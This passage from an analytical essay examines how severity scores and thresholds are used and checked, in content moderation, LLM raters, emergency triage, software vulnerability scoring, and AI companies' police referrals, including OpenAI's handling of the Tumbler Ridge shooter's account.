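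Jiang and colleagues warn against taking the rankings as policy. Ordinary users may not know the effects of some content; Americans, for instance, ranked eating disorder content surprisingly low. The survey also translated categories written mainly from an American point of view, so it may have missed harms that people in other countries would have named.

### What commercial scores measure

Operators who buy or publish severity scores rarely express severity in money. Microsoft sells filters that grade content by severity level, OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that returns scores between 0 and 1, and Meta ranks posts for human review by three factors.

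| Score | What the company says it measures |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, severity level | How severe the consequences of showing the content would be |
| OpenAI, category score | How confident the model is that the content belongs in a category |
| Meta, severity | How likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline |
| Meta, virality | How quickly people are sharing it |
| Meta, likelihood of violating | How likely it is to break Meta's rules |

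Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* describes a severity scale for text that runs from 0 to 7. Users can shorten it to four levels (0, 2, 4 and 6) by merging neighbouring ones. In its guardrails documentation, Microsoft calls the four levels safe, low, medium and high, and defines them for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

The levels are meant to reflect consequences, but their definitions depend heavily on how the content is presented. Violent scenes in fiction usually count as low, and graphic descriptions as medium. Praising terrorist killings and planning an attack both count as high. Instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm count as medium, so they can rank below a slogan that praises a terrorist killing. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* rates explicit and severe harmful instructions as high in its general description, which doesn't quite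 match these definitions.

One low-severity example for self-harm is a message from someone who has thoughts of hurting themselves after a friend's death and asks for advice. A low level makes sense if severity means harm to readers. But an operator who used the levels to find people in crisis would put this person near the back of the queue.

The threshold setting is also easy to misread. Setting it to low makes the filter flag everything rated low severity or higher, which is the most it can flag, but Microsoft labels this the least restrictive setting.

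OpenAI's moderation tool scores content in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Each score gives the model's confidence that the category applies, not the severity of the content. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence because it shows violence, though it may harm nobody. A credible threat in guarded language could score much lower. Some categories cover more severe content, such as harassment that includes a threat, but a higher score within a category only means the model is more confident.

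OpenAI doesn't state the score at which the tool flags content, or claim that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance. It warns that customers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate after model updates, so a fixed threshold could start to flag a different share of the same traffic. It also says that a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. Pramod and colleagues found the same weakness in monitors that judge content.

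### How Meta orders its review queue

Meta comes closest to using all three numbers. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) says software may remove content automatically when a violation is nearly certain, and that it ranks less certain cases for human reviewers. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives terrorism, suicide and rule-breaking viral posts as examples of content reviewed first. Meta says reviewers previously spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about mild or harmless posts.

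Meta describes severity as a likelihood, though, so two of its three factors are probabilities and neither measures the amount of harm. Read literally, this would rank a post very likely to cause a small upset above one with a modest chance of leading to a death. The queue probably doesn't work that way, because Meta also says it prioritizes severe content that could cause offline harm. Outsiders can't check, because Meta doesn't publish the formula or the weights.

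Virality measures how fast a post is spreading, not how many people have seen it. This makes it useful for ordering a review queue, because a fast-spreading post with 1,000 views may have more future viewers to protect than an old post with a million. A private message to one child will never go viral, so severity alone has to move it up the queue.

### Measuring agreement

Someone still has to supply the severity judgements that train or test these systems, and researchers usually check them by asking whether raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers harmful. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

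κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two raters agree on 86 answers, kappa is only 0.22. If each had called half the answers harmful, the same 86 agreements would give 0.72.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows how large the correction for chance can be. It compared a language model's severity scores with human judgements of 100 counselling dialogues. The model agreed with people 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 64% to 80% agreement. *MHSafeEval* describes the alignment as strong, which is generous. The comparison excluded cases that a person judged neutral and reduced five severity levels to harmful or not harmful, so it can't show whether the model can distinguish a 2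 from a 5.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters and can treat a gap of three levels as worse than a gap of one. It is

α = 1 − Do/De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, used it to compare four raters. They agreed better on whether a prompt was harmful (0.63) than on how severe it was (0.43 to 0.56). Their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they put the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. A team that sent everything rated 3 or above to review would get very different workloads from these raters, even though they agree about which categories are worse.

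In *DisaBench*, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 cases. A fifth person then judged 57 of the disputed cases (40%) harmful, while 17.5% of the cases on which raters agreed were judged harmful. Researchers who drop disputed cases, or the middle of a scale as McKenzie and colleagues did with their 1-to-10 stakes ratings, may therefore remove a disproportionate share of the harmful cases.

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the mix of cases. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of models' answers on five levels, with an overall alpha of 0.80. Clear refusals are easy to rate, but for one model, Pixtral 12B, the raters still disagreed noticeably at the severe end of the scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.55 for judging whether each of 225 prompts was harmful. These prompts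 were deliberately chosen as borderline cases that a strong guard model had misclassified, so lower agreement was likely even with equally careful raters.

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the same five-point ratings had low agreement by alpha but high agreement by Gwet's AC2. Most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were between opposite ends of the scale. The researchers attribute the gap to AC2's lighter penalty for near misses. It could also come from ratings being concentrated in one category, which raises the agreement expected by chance and lowers alpha. If an operator's threshold lies between those two lowest levels, a high AC2 is weak evidence that raters agree on which items cross it.

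### Language models as raters

*StereoTales* (2026) compared how 23 language models and human raters judged the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. For a typical association, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but they avoided the top of the scale, which people used more often. If a model replaced the human raters, a threshold set on human ratings could therefore miss the worst cases.

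Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked at this problem in more detail for hate speech. They had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. They then used a Rasch model, which separates the effects of the comment, the question and the rater. The logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one answer over the next milder one is

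comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's strictness − threshold for that answer.

A strict rater here is one who is less likely to call a given comment hateful. One extra unit of strictness lowers the chance of the more hateful answer from 50% to 27%. If a rater is equally strict about every comment, the order of the comments stays the same, but fewer pass a fixed threshold.

The models and the people ordered the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.916, but compared with people, the models set a much higher bar for calling a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal than for calling it disrespectful. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to set higher bars (a correlation of 0.52), so an operator who upgrades the second-stage model may get fewer flags from the same traffic.

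Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the answer options worked as a scale. A comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree", but the models' thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with each other on violence, with an alpha of 0.76. Human raters had trouble with the same kind of scale, and the genocide question had already been reduced from five answers to two for that reason.

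### Errors that raters share

High agreement shows that raters respond to a case in the same way, but they could all be responding to the wrong feature. If ten raters give every angry message a 5 and every polite one a 1, kappa is perfect, yet they will also give a 1 to a polite request for help poisoning someone.

Adding raters doesn't correct a bias they all share. Suppose each rating equals the true severity plus a shared bias B and independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings is off by B, plus noise of about σ/√n. If 25 raters share a bias of one level too low on polite messages, and each has noise of one level, averaging reduces the noise to 0.2 levels, but the result is still one level too low. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share more biases than people do, so agreement among them should be treated with particular caution.

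More detailed instructions can make raters agree without making them right, if the instructions direct everyone to judge by tone. Asking about something closer to the harm helps more, as Anthropic's rubric does by counting what an attacker obtained, but people still have to decide what the rubric includes. An operator needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as what happened to the people involved, to detect an error that every rater shares. Hospitals can compare a triage score with the patient's later outcome, but a platform that removes a threatening post seldom learns whether the writer meant the threat.

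## Emergency triage and software flaws: severity ratings checked against outcomes

Hospitals and software security teams also ration attention by judging severity early, from limited signs. An emergency nurse has a few minutes to decide who can wait, and a security team has to decide which of thousands of known software flaws to fix this month. Later events show how good the ratings were, for low-rated cases as well as high-rated ones. A patient sent to the waiting room usually still sees a doctor and leaves a medical record, whereas a platform learns almost nothing about a conversation that its first stage scored too low.

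### How a nurse assigns a level

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the *Emergency Severity Index* (ESI), which sorts patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. In version 4, the nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient gets level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or hard to rouse, or is the patient in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient gets level 2.
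3. How many types of hospital resource will the patient need? The answer "none" means level 5, and "one" means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level in a danger zone? If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the patient gets level 3.

Blood tests, X-rays and intravenous fluids each count as one type of resource, but tablets and simple wound care don't count. The answer to the third question therefore predicts workload. A patient with a sore ankle who needs only an X-ray gets level 4, but also needing a blood test would make it level 3.

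### Five million ratings compared with later care

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the severity level the nurse assigned with the care that followed in 5,315,176 adult visits. The visits were between 2016 and 2020 at 21 emergency departments in northern California run by the health group Kaiser Permanente.

Five emergency doctors and three nurses first listed the interventions that indicate serious illness. *Immediate life-saving care* includes putting a patient on a ventilator or admitting them to intensive care within an hour of arrival. *Other critical care* includes the same steps after the first hour, and certain critical drugs at any time. The team then defined *undertriage* (a triage level that was not urgent enough) and *overtriage* (one that was too urgent) based on the care each patient later needed.

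| Level assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | fewer than two types of resource and no immediate or other critical care |
| 2 | immediate life-saving care | fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | immediate or other critical care | fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | two or more types of resource, any listed intervention, or a hospital admission | no resources |
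| 5 | any resource, any listed intervention, or a hospital admission | not possible |

A computer applied these definitions to every visit. Clinicians who couldn't see its classifications reviewed 200 records and agreed with 96% of them.

Nurses overtriaged 28.9% of patients and undertriaged 3.3%. Many of these errors were small, so Sax and colleagues also counted the ones most likely to matter. About 1.1% of all visits involved serious undertriage, such as assigning level 3 to someone who needed critical care. In 7.0% of visits, a patient assigned level 2 or 3 used no resources before leaving.

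Levels 1 and 2 together work much like a first stage, because they move patients to the front of the queue. Their escalation rate was 18%. Recall was 65.9% for patients who needed immediate or other critical care, and the false positive rate was 16.6%. The paper reports a positive predictive value (precision) of 3.3, but its own counts imply that precision was about 11% and that about 3.1% of patients were critically ill.

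Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to about 86% of patients who needed immediate life-saving care and about 62% of those who needed other critical care. Only 39% of the first group got level 1. Serious misses included patients with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, who got level 4, and patients in septic shock who needed a breathing tube, who got level 3.

Nurses assigned level 3 to 61% of all patients, including at least two in five of the critically ill patients they rated too low. Moving everyone at level 3 to level 2 would catch those patients, but it would also put nearly 80% of all patients at the front of the queue.

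### When the wait or the treatment changes the outcome

Nearly 12,000 of the undertriaged patients rated level 3 received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. They make up about a fifth of the critically ill patients whom nurses rated too low. More than half of them were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, and some may have become ill because they waited for hours without food. If so, the nurse rated them correctly at the time, and the resulting delay helped cause the emergency. If this were true of all the patients given dextrose, recall would have been about 71% instead of 65.9%.

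Treatment can distort the result in the other direction. When a nurse gives level 2 to a patient with early signs of a dangerous infection, prompt treatment may keep the patient out of intensive care. If that treatment included nothing on the critical list, the visit then counts as a false alarm in the 11% precision figure, so true precision is probably higher. The definition of overtriage handles this case better, because a level 2 patient who needed two or more types of resource counts as correctly rated regardless of how well they recovered.

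The choice of outcome can affect the measured error rate as much as the nurse's skill does. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and judged ESI by whether they went on to a critical care unit. On that measure, nurses overtriaged 65.5% of patients and undertriaged 1.3%. These figures differ from the Californian ones partly because chest pain calls for caution. The outcome was also stricter, so a rating counted as an error if the patient needed several tests and then went home.

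Most earlier studies of triage relied on expert opinion rather than outcomes (over 75%, according to a review cited by Sax and colleagues). For example, *Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System* (Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh, 2020) compared junior paramedics' ratings in a Malaysian hospital with those of an expert panel. A panel can share the paramedics' mistakes, as the raters of online content in the previous section could, but whether a patient later needs a ventilator doesn't depend on anyone's opinion at triage.

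### Which patients nurses misjudged

Nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of white patients. After adjusting for age, hospital, vital signs and other differences, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage and a 5% higher risk of overtriage. Men, younger patients and people from poorer neighbourhoods also had a higher risk of both errors. People aged 80 or over had a one-third lower risk of undertriage than people under 30.

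Undertriage and overtriage were both higher for Black patients. A stricter threshold alone would have raised undertriage and lowered overtriage, so the pattern suggests that the ratings carried less information about these patients, which moving the threshold for one group can't correct. The overtriage figure needs some caution because it depends on how many tests doctors ordered. If they ordered fewer for Black patients with the same condition, some correct ratings would count as overtriage.

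A patient's history also predicted mistakes. The risk of undertriage was 30% higher for patients on insulin or a similar drug, and about 37% higher for those who had recently been in intensive care. Neither fact may be apparent when a patient walks in and describes mild symptoms, but both are usually in the medical record. Sax and colleagues suggest showing the nurse an automatic flag.

Software could go further and predict severity from the whole record, and Sax and colleagues describe two attempts to do this. Levin and colleagues found that an electronic triage system separated mid-level patients better than ESI version 4 and identified more of those who needed admission. Fenn and colleagues predicted hospital and intensive care admissions with high accuracy on new patients, but nobody had yet studied their models in live use. Because admission is also a doctor's decision, a model trained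 on admissions can learn doctors' habits as well as patients' needs.

### How the software severity score works

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) gives each known software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 are "critical". In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw:

- Four concern the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link.
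- Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability.
- One concerns *scope*, meaning whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw.

According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from a security company, each answer has a numerical value, and the formula turns these values into an impact score and an exploitability score. For a flaw with unchanged scope, they are

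impact = 6.42·[1 − (1 − C)·(1 − I)·(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22·AV·AC·PR·UI.

C, I and A stand for the three kinds of damage, each scored 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. The other four letters stand for the answers about the attack, in the order above. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the scope changes, the impact formula is slightly different and the sum is multiplied by 1.08.

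Half of this formula has little to do with how bad the damage would be. If two flaws both give an attacker full control once a user opens a file, the one that can be exploited over a network scores 8.8, while the one that requires the attack to start on the machine itself scores 7.8. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, explains that network attacks score higher because more people could carry them out. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, therefore counts something close to likelihood as severity.

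The score also leaves out much of what would determine the loss. FIRST lists the number of customers affected, the money lost and the threat to life among the factors a company has to consider separately. The base score reflects a reasonable worst case. Companies can adjust it for their own systems and for signs of real attacks, but public databases usually publish only the base score.

### The same flaw, scored twice

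Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. The flaws were of common types, and the study focused on three questions that experts had called difficult.

One flaw was *stored cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs in the browser of everyone who opens it. Under the official guidance, this attack needs another person's action, because someone has to visit the page, but only 58% of the analysts agreed. The scope also changes under the guidance, and only about 40% chose that answer.

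These two answers can decide whether a company fixes the flaw. The CVSS formula gives the following scores for a flaw of this type that is easy to exploit over a network, needs no access rights, and does a low level of damage to confidentiality and integrity:

| | Another person has to act | Nobody else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Scope changed | 6.1 | 7.2 |

The official answers give a score of 6.1. Under a rule to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more, only analysts who chose the bottom right-hand cell would send this one for repair. If the two answers were independent, that would be about one analyst in six.

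Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, with 27 going up and 24 going down. This near-even split looks like random error, which averaging over several analysts would reduce. Averaging wouldn't correct the errors on the scope question, where most analysts gave the same wrong answer.

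Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Analysts who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. One participant had already decided that a flaw was minor and chose an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. A detailed formula doesn't prevent this, because analysts can choose inputs that match their general impression of a flaw.

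Version 4.0, released in November 2023, changed both of the troublesome questions. It replaces the question about scope with separate scores for damage to other systems. It also distinguishes passive from active involvement by another person, and classes most stored cross-site scripting as passive. Wunder and colleagues tested version 3.1, so their results don't show whether analysts agree more under version 4.0.

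### Two rules for what to fix first

FIRST also publishes the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe attackers trying to exploit a flaw within 30 days. A machine-learning model estimates this from information about the flaw, such as whether attack code is public. The developers trained version 3 on 6.4 million observed attempts, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023).

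The security field has its own names for three quantities that appear throughout safety review:

- *Effort* is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for repair. It corresponds to the escalation rate.
- *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, which is recall.
- *Efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit, which is precision.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* compares two rules on 139,473 flaws with CVSS version 3 scores. Sensors recorded exploitation attempts against 3,852 of these flaws in October 2023, a base rate of 2.8%. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published in March 2025 by Empirical Security, which now develops EPSS, repeats the comparison on about 239,000 flaws. It sets the EPSS threshold so that both rules have roughly the same coverage.

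| Rule | Data | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | October 2023 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more (version 3) | October 2023 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | published March 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS at similar coverage (version 4) | published March 2025 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

In the 2023 comparison, a team following the CVSS rule would have fixed about 25 flaws for each one that attackers tried to exploit, compared with about 1.5 under the EPSS rule. But the EPSS rule would also have left 1,417 exploited flaws unfixed, twice as many as the CVSS rule. The 2025 comparison is easier to interpret because it holds coverage steady, and there EPSS takes about one-eighth as much effort as CVSS.

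The CVSS rule did only a little better than chance. It selected 57.4% of the flaws and covered 82.2% of the exploited ones, while a random selection of the same size would have covered 57.4%. The rule also selects far more flaws than most companies can repair. According to FIRST, companies can repair an average of 10% to 15% of their open flaws each month. A team that could fix 15% of all flaws and chose them at random from the CVSS list would cover about 21% of the exploited ones.

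Starting with the highest CVSS scores helps somewhat. In the data set used for *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), a CVSS cut-off of 9 selected 12% of all flaws and 25% of the exploited ones. That is twice as many exploited flaws as random selection would find, but only 8.5% of the selected flaws were exploited.

FIRST doesn't recommend a particular EPSS threshold and calls its own 10% figure arbitrary, because the right threshold depends on a company's budget and tolerance for risk. The effect of a threshold can also change when the model does. Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* reports that after version 4 added evidence from malware, the same threshold selected a different share of flaws. OpenAI warns users of its moderation tool that they may need to recalibrate after model updates, and the same is true for EPSS users.

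Empirical Security announced version 5 of EPSS for 15 June 2026. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new model scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025. The announcement gives no figures for effort, coverage or efficiency, and the company sells support for EPSS, so an independent test would be useful.

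### What the exploitation data leave out

The comparison favours EPSS because the test measures what EPSS learns to predict. CVSS is meant to measure technical severity, and FIRST warns against using it to measure risk. The figures show that severity scores predict attackers' behaviour poorly, but we can't tell from them whether CVSS ranks the most damaging flaws first, because nobody recorded the damage.

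A company that used only EPSS could make the opposite mistake by fixing a flaw that has a 60% chance of attack but affects only a test machine with no data before one that has a 3% chance but could let someone shut down a hospital's equipment. The cost rule from the first section needs an estimate of the loss in each case, which neither score provides. *Assessing vulnerability risks*, from the US Medicare agency (CMS), also notes that EPSS covers attempts against any system anywhere. A company therefore still has to work out whether its own systems are exposed.

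FIRST counts attempts whether or not they succeed. This avoids part of the problem that treatment causes in hospitals, since a decoy machine can record an attack on a flaw that most companies have already repaired. But it also means a thousand failed attempts and a disastrous theft both count simply as exploitation.

The sensors miss some attacks, and they are less likely to detect an attacker who quietly uses a flaw against one target than one who scans the whole internet. A missed attack makes the flaw look unexploited in both the training data and the test, so the model's coverage appears better than it is. Suppose attackers had exploited another 1,000 flaws undetected in October 2023, and EPSS had scored all of them below 10%. True coverage would have been about 50% instead of the measured 63.2%.

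### Cases that respond to the rating

Most patients want the triage nurse to understand what is wrong, though some exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner or hide an embarrassing cause. Even so, nurses missed a third of the critically ill patients. A safety reviewer who has equally limited information and is dealing with people trying to look harmless should expect to miss more.

Attackers choose which software flaws to exploit, and they can read the same public scores as everyone else. FIRST considers two possible reactions when an official list names a flaw as exploited. Attackers may abandon it because companies rush to repair it, or the publicity may attract more of them. EPSS can adjust to either because it receives new evidence of attacks every day, including attacks on flaws it had scored low. A platform could update its classifier as often, but it mostly sees outcomes for the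 cases it chose to review.

Hospitals have a smaller version of this gap. Sax and colleagues excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, and patients whom the nurse judged least urgent are the most likely to leave. If any of the low-urgency patients who left were critically ill, the nurses' true recall was lower than 65.9%.

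## Reports to the police by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety teams sometimes have to decide whether to report a written threat to the police. This adds another threshold to the cascade, because the company refers only the most serious of the cases its reviewers read. Police can do things reviewers can't, such as visit the writer's home and look for weapons.

Police investigators have limited time, and the company doesn't pay for it. Under the first section's cost rule, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. A company will refer too many cases if it ignores the cost to the police, and too few if it ignores the loss to victims. Laws and lawsuits determine how much of that cost and loss the company bears, and they treat child abuse very differently from threats of violence.

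### Meta's reports of child sexual abuse

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes them to the police. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and raised the fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. A company must report even if the child is in no immediate danger and the police probably can't use the information.

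The quality of Meta's reports became an issue in a 2026 trial in New Mexico. The state's attorney general claims that Facebook and Instagram let adults contact children to obtain sexually explicit images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026). *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that New Mexico officials testified that many of Meta's tips were "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, said the federal reporting law led the company to send too many tips, some of them potentially useless.

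Sinha disputes the cause of the over-reporting but not that it happens. An automated classifier with a low threshold could also produce many useless tips. Both explanations could be true, since a company that fears a fine has reason to set its threshold low. The number of bad tips isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Investigators would need to know how Meta detected each case and compare the share of usable tips from each detection method.

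Anthropic, which makes far fewer reports, publishes part of this breakdown. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A classifier for new images produced 13%, and 1% concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports of each kind the police could use.

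Too many poor tips can reduce the number of children investigators help. Suppose a police unit has time to open 1,000 tips a year and receives 2,000 from a company, of which 400 are usable. If the unit can't tell in advance which ones are usable, it will open about 200 usable tips. If the company then lowers its threshold and sends 4,000 tips, of which 440 are usable, the unit will open only about 110 usable tips, even though the company sent 10% more of them.

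More tips don't cause this harm if the extra ones are as good as the old ones. In the example, if the unit received 4,000 tips and 800 were usable, it would still get about 200 usable tips. A reliable score for each tip would also help, because investigators could start with the most promising and leave the weakest unopened. Meta already ranks posts for its own reviewers, and the police need such a ranking at least as much.

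A company can also send many tips without finding most of the abuse. The New Mexico jury heard that Meta was sending an overwhelming number of tips to NCMEC while groomers could still reach children on its platform, according to MLex, a legal news service. Brian Levine, who directs a university cybersecurity institute, contrasted this with a playground, where adults watch the children. Meta's lawyer had told the jury that the company repeatedly warned users that some harmful content gets past its safeguards.

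Both criticisms of Meta can be correct because they concern different harms. Known images are easy to match, but grooming can look like an ordinary friendly conversation until late in the contact. A company could report nearly every known image and still miss most grooming.

Changes in reporting also make crime figures harder to interpret. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* attributes a large increase in police-reported online child abuse to rising prevalence and changing digital risks. Lower reporting thresholds could also raise these figures, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

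### Bans and appeals

Companies can also ban accounts, and reverse bans they find were mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations that ranged from harmful use to using Claude from an unsupported region. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans.

The number of people Anthropic wrongly banned is probably between 42,000 and about 1.2 million, and neither percentage is the error rate. The higher figure assumes that people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. It is probably too high, because people have more reason to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. The lower figure is probably too low, because some wrongly banned users will have given up or opened another account.

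A police referral is harder to undo. The person may not know about it until officers arrive, and learning later that the threat was a joke doesn't reverse a search or an arrest.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. The only suspect is Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

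Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

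OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, a Vancouver station, that it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". It said a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reports that OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral and decided against it. OpenAI's statements describe the conversations only in general terms, so outsiders can't check how close the case was to the threshold.

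The most detailed report of the disagreement inside OpenAI comes from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. According to that report, about a dozen employees reviewed the user's account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided not to. Edelson is a law firm, not a neutral source. Its version is consistent with OpenAI's confirmation that staff considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement or say who made the decision.

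The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police earlier.

The classifier found the account and the reviewers recognised a serious violation, but the case did not meet the last threshold, the one for reporting to the police. A more sensitive classifier would have made no difference to this account, although OpenAI has also promised to reassess its automated thresholds for violence periodically.

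After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account that its system for detecting returning users had missed. Banning someone can make them harder to monitor, because their next account starts with no record of earlier flags. OpenAI shared the second account with the police and said it would improve its detection of people who return after a ban.

### What "credible" and "imminent" ask of a reviewer

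OpenAI has described its standard for referring cases to the police in at least three ways. Futurism quotes an earlier announcement that reviewers may refer a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that the standard was an imminent and credible *risk*, while O'Leary's letter referred to credible and imminent *planning*. The planning standard is the narrowest, because a person can be dangerous without having written down a plan.

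A threat is *credible* if the writer means it and could carry it out, and a reviewer has to judge both. The same violent scene might come from a novelist, an angry teenager or someone rehearsing an attack. The reviewer can't check whether there is a gun in the house, and a user who claims to own one may be lying. Past conversations help only if they are on the same account and the user was candid in them.

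Whether a danger is *imminent* depends on when it would happen, which may not be clear from a conversation. If someone has a 2% chance of attacking other people within a year, spread evenly across the weeks, the chance in the coming week is about 0.04%. A reviewer looking for imminent danger would probably take no action, although the risk over the year is far higher than an ordinary user's.

The requirement makes more sense for disclosures that bypass the courts. If an attack may happen tonight, nobody has time to get a warrant, so a company has a strong reason to hand over private messages without one. The police may have time to use the normal legal process when the danger is months away, but they won't start it unless someone tells them about the danger.

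The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers may have been right, on the evidence they had in June, that an attack was not imminent. If they were, the mistake was in the standard, and more careful reviewers would have made the same decision under it.

Reviewers usually look for a target, a weapon and a time because these details suggest planning. But a checklist of such details would tend to catch people who are showing off, who can name all three in one sentence, and miss people with real plans, who may not discuss any of them with a chatbot.

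### How OpenAI changed its standard

O'Leary says OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

A company can always rewrite a rule to catch one known case, so this last statement is little evidence of how many other dangerous users the new rule would catch. It is also no evidence of how many harmless users OpenAI would now refer. The letter contains a promise of transparency about referrals but no count of them under either standard.

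O'Leary dates OpenAI's work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February 2026, so at least some of the revision probably began before the shooting. A new threshold applied only to new flags would not have covered an account that OpenAI had already banned. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of earlier bans. Such a review could have found similar cases with relatively little work, since reviewers had already identified them as serious.

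OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better referrals to local helplines for users in distress. The contacts should save time once OpenAI decides to report someone, but they don't help it make that decision.

### Reasons for a high threshold

Solomon told reporters that Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Few people would object to that in a clear case, but a company might have to report many unclear cases to catch a real threat.

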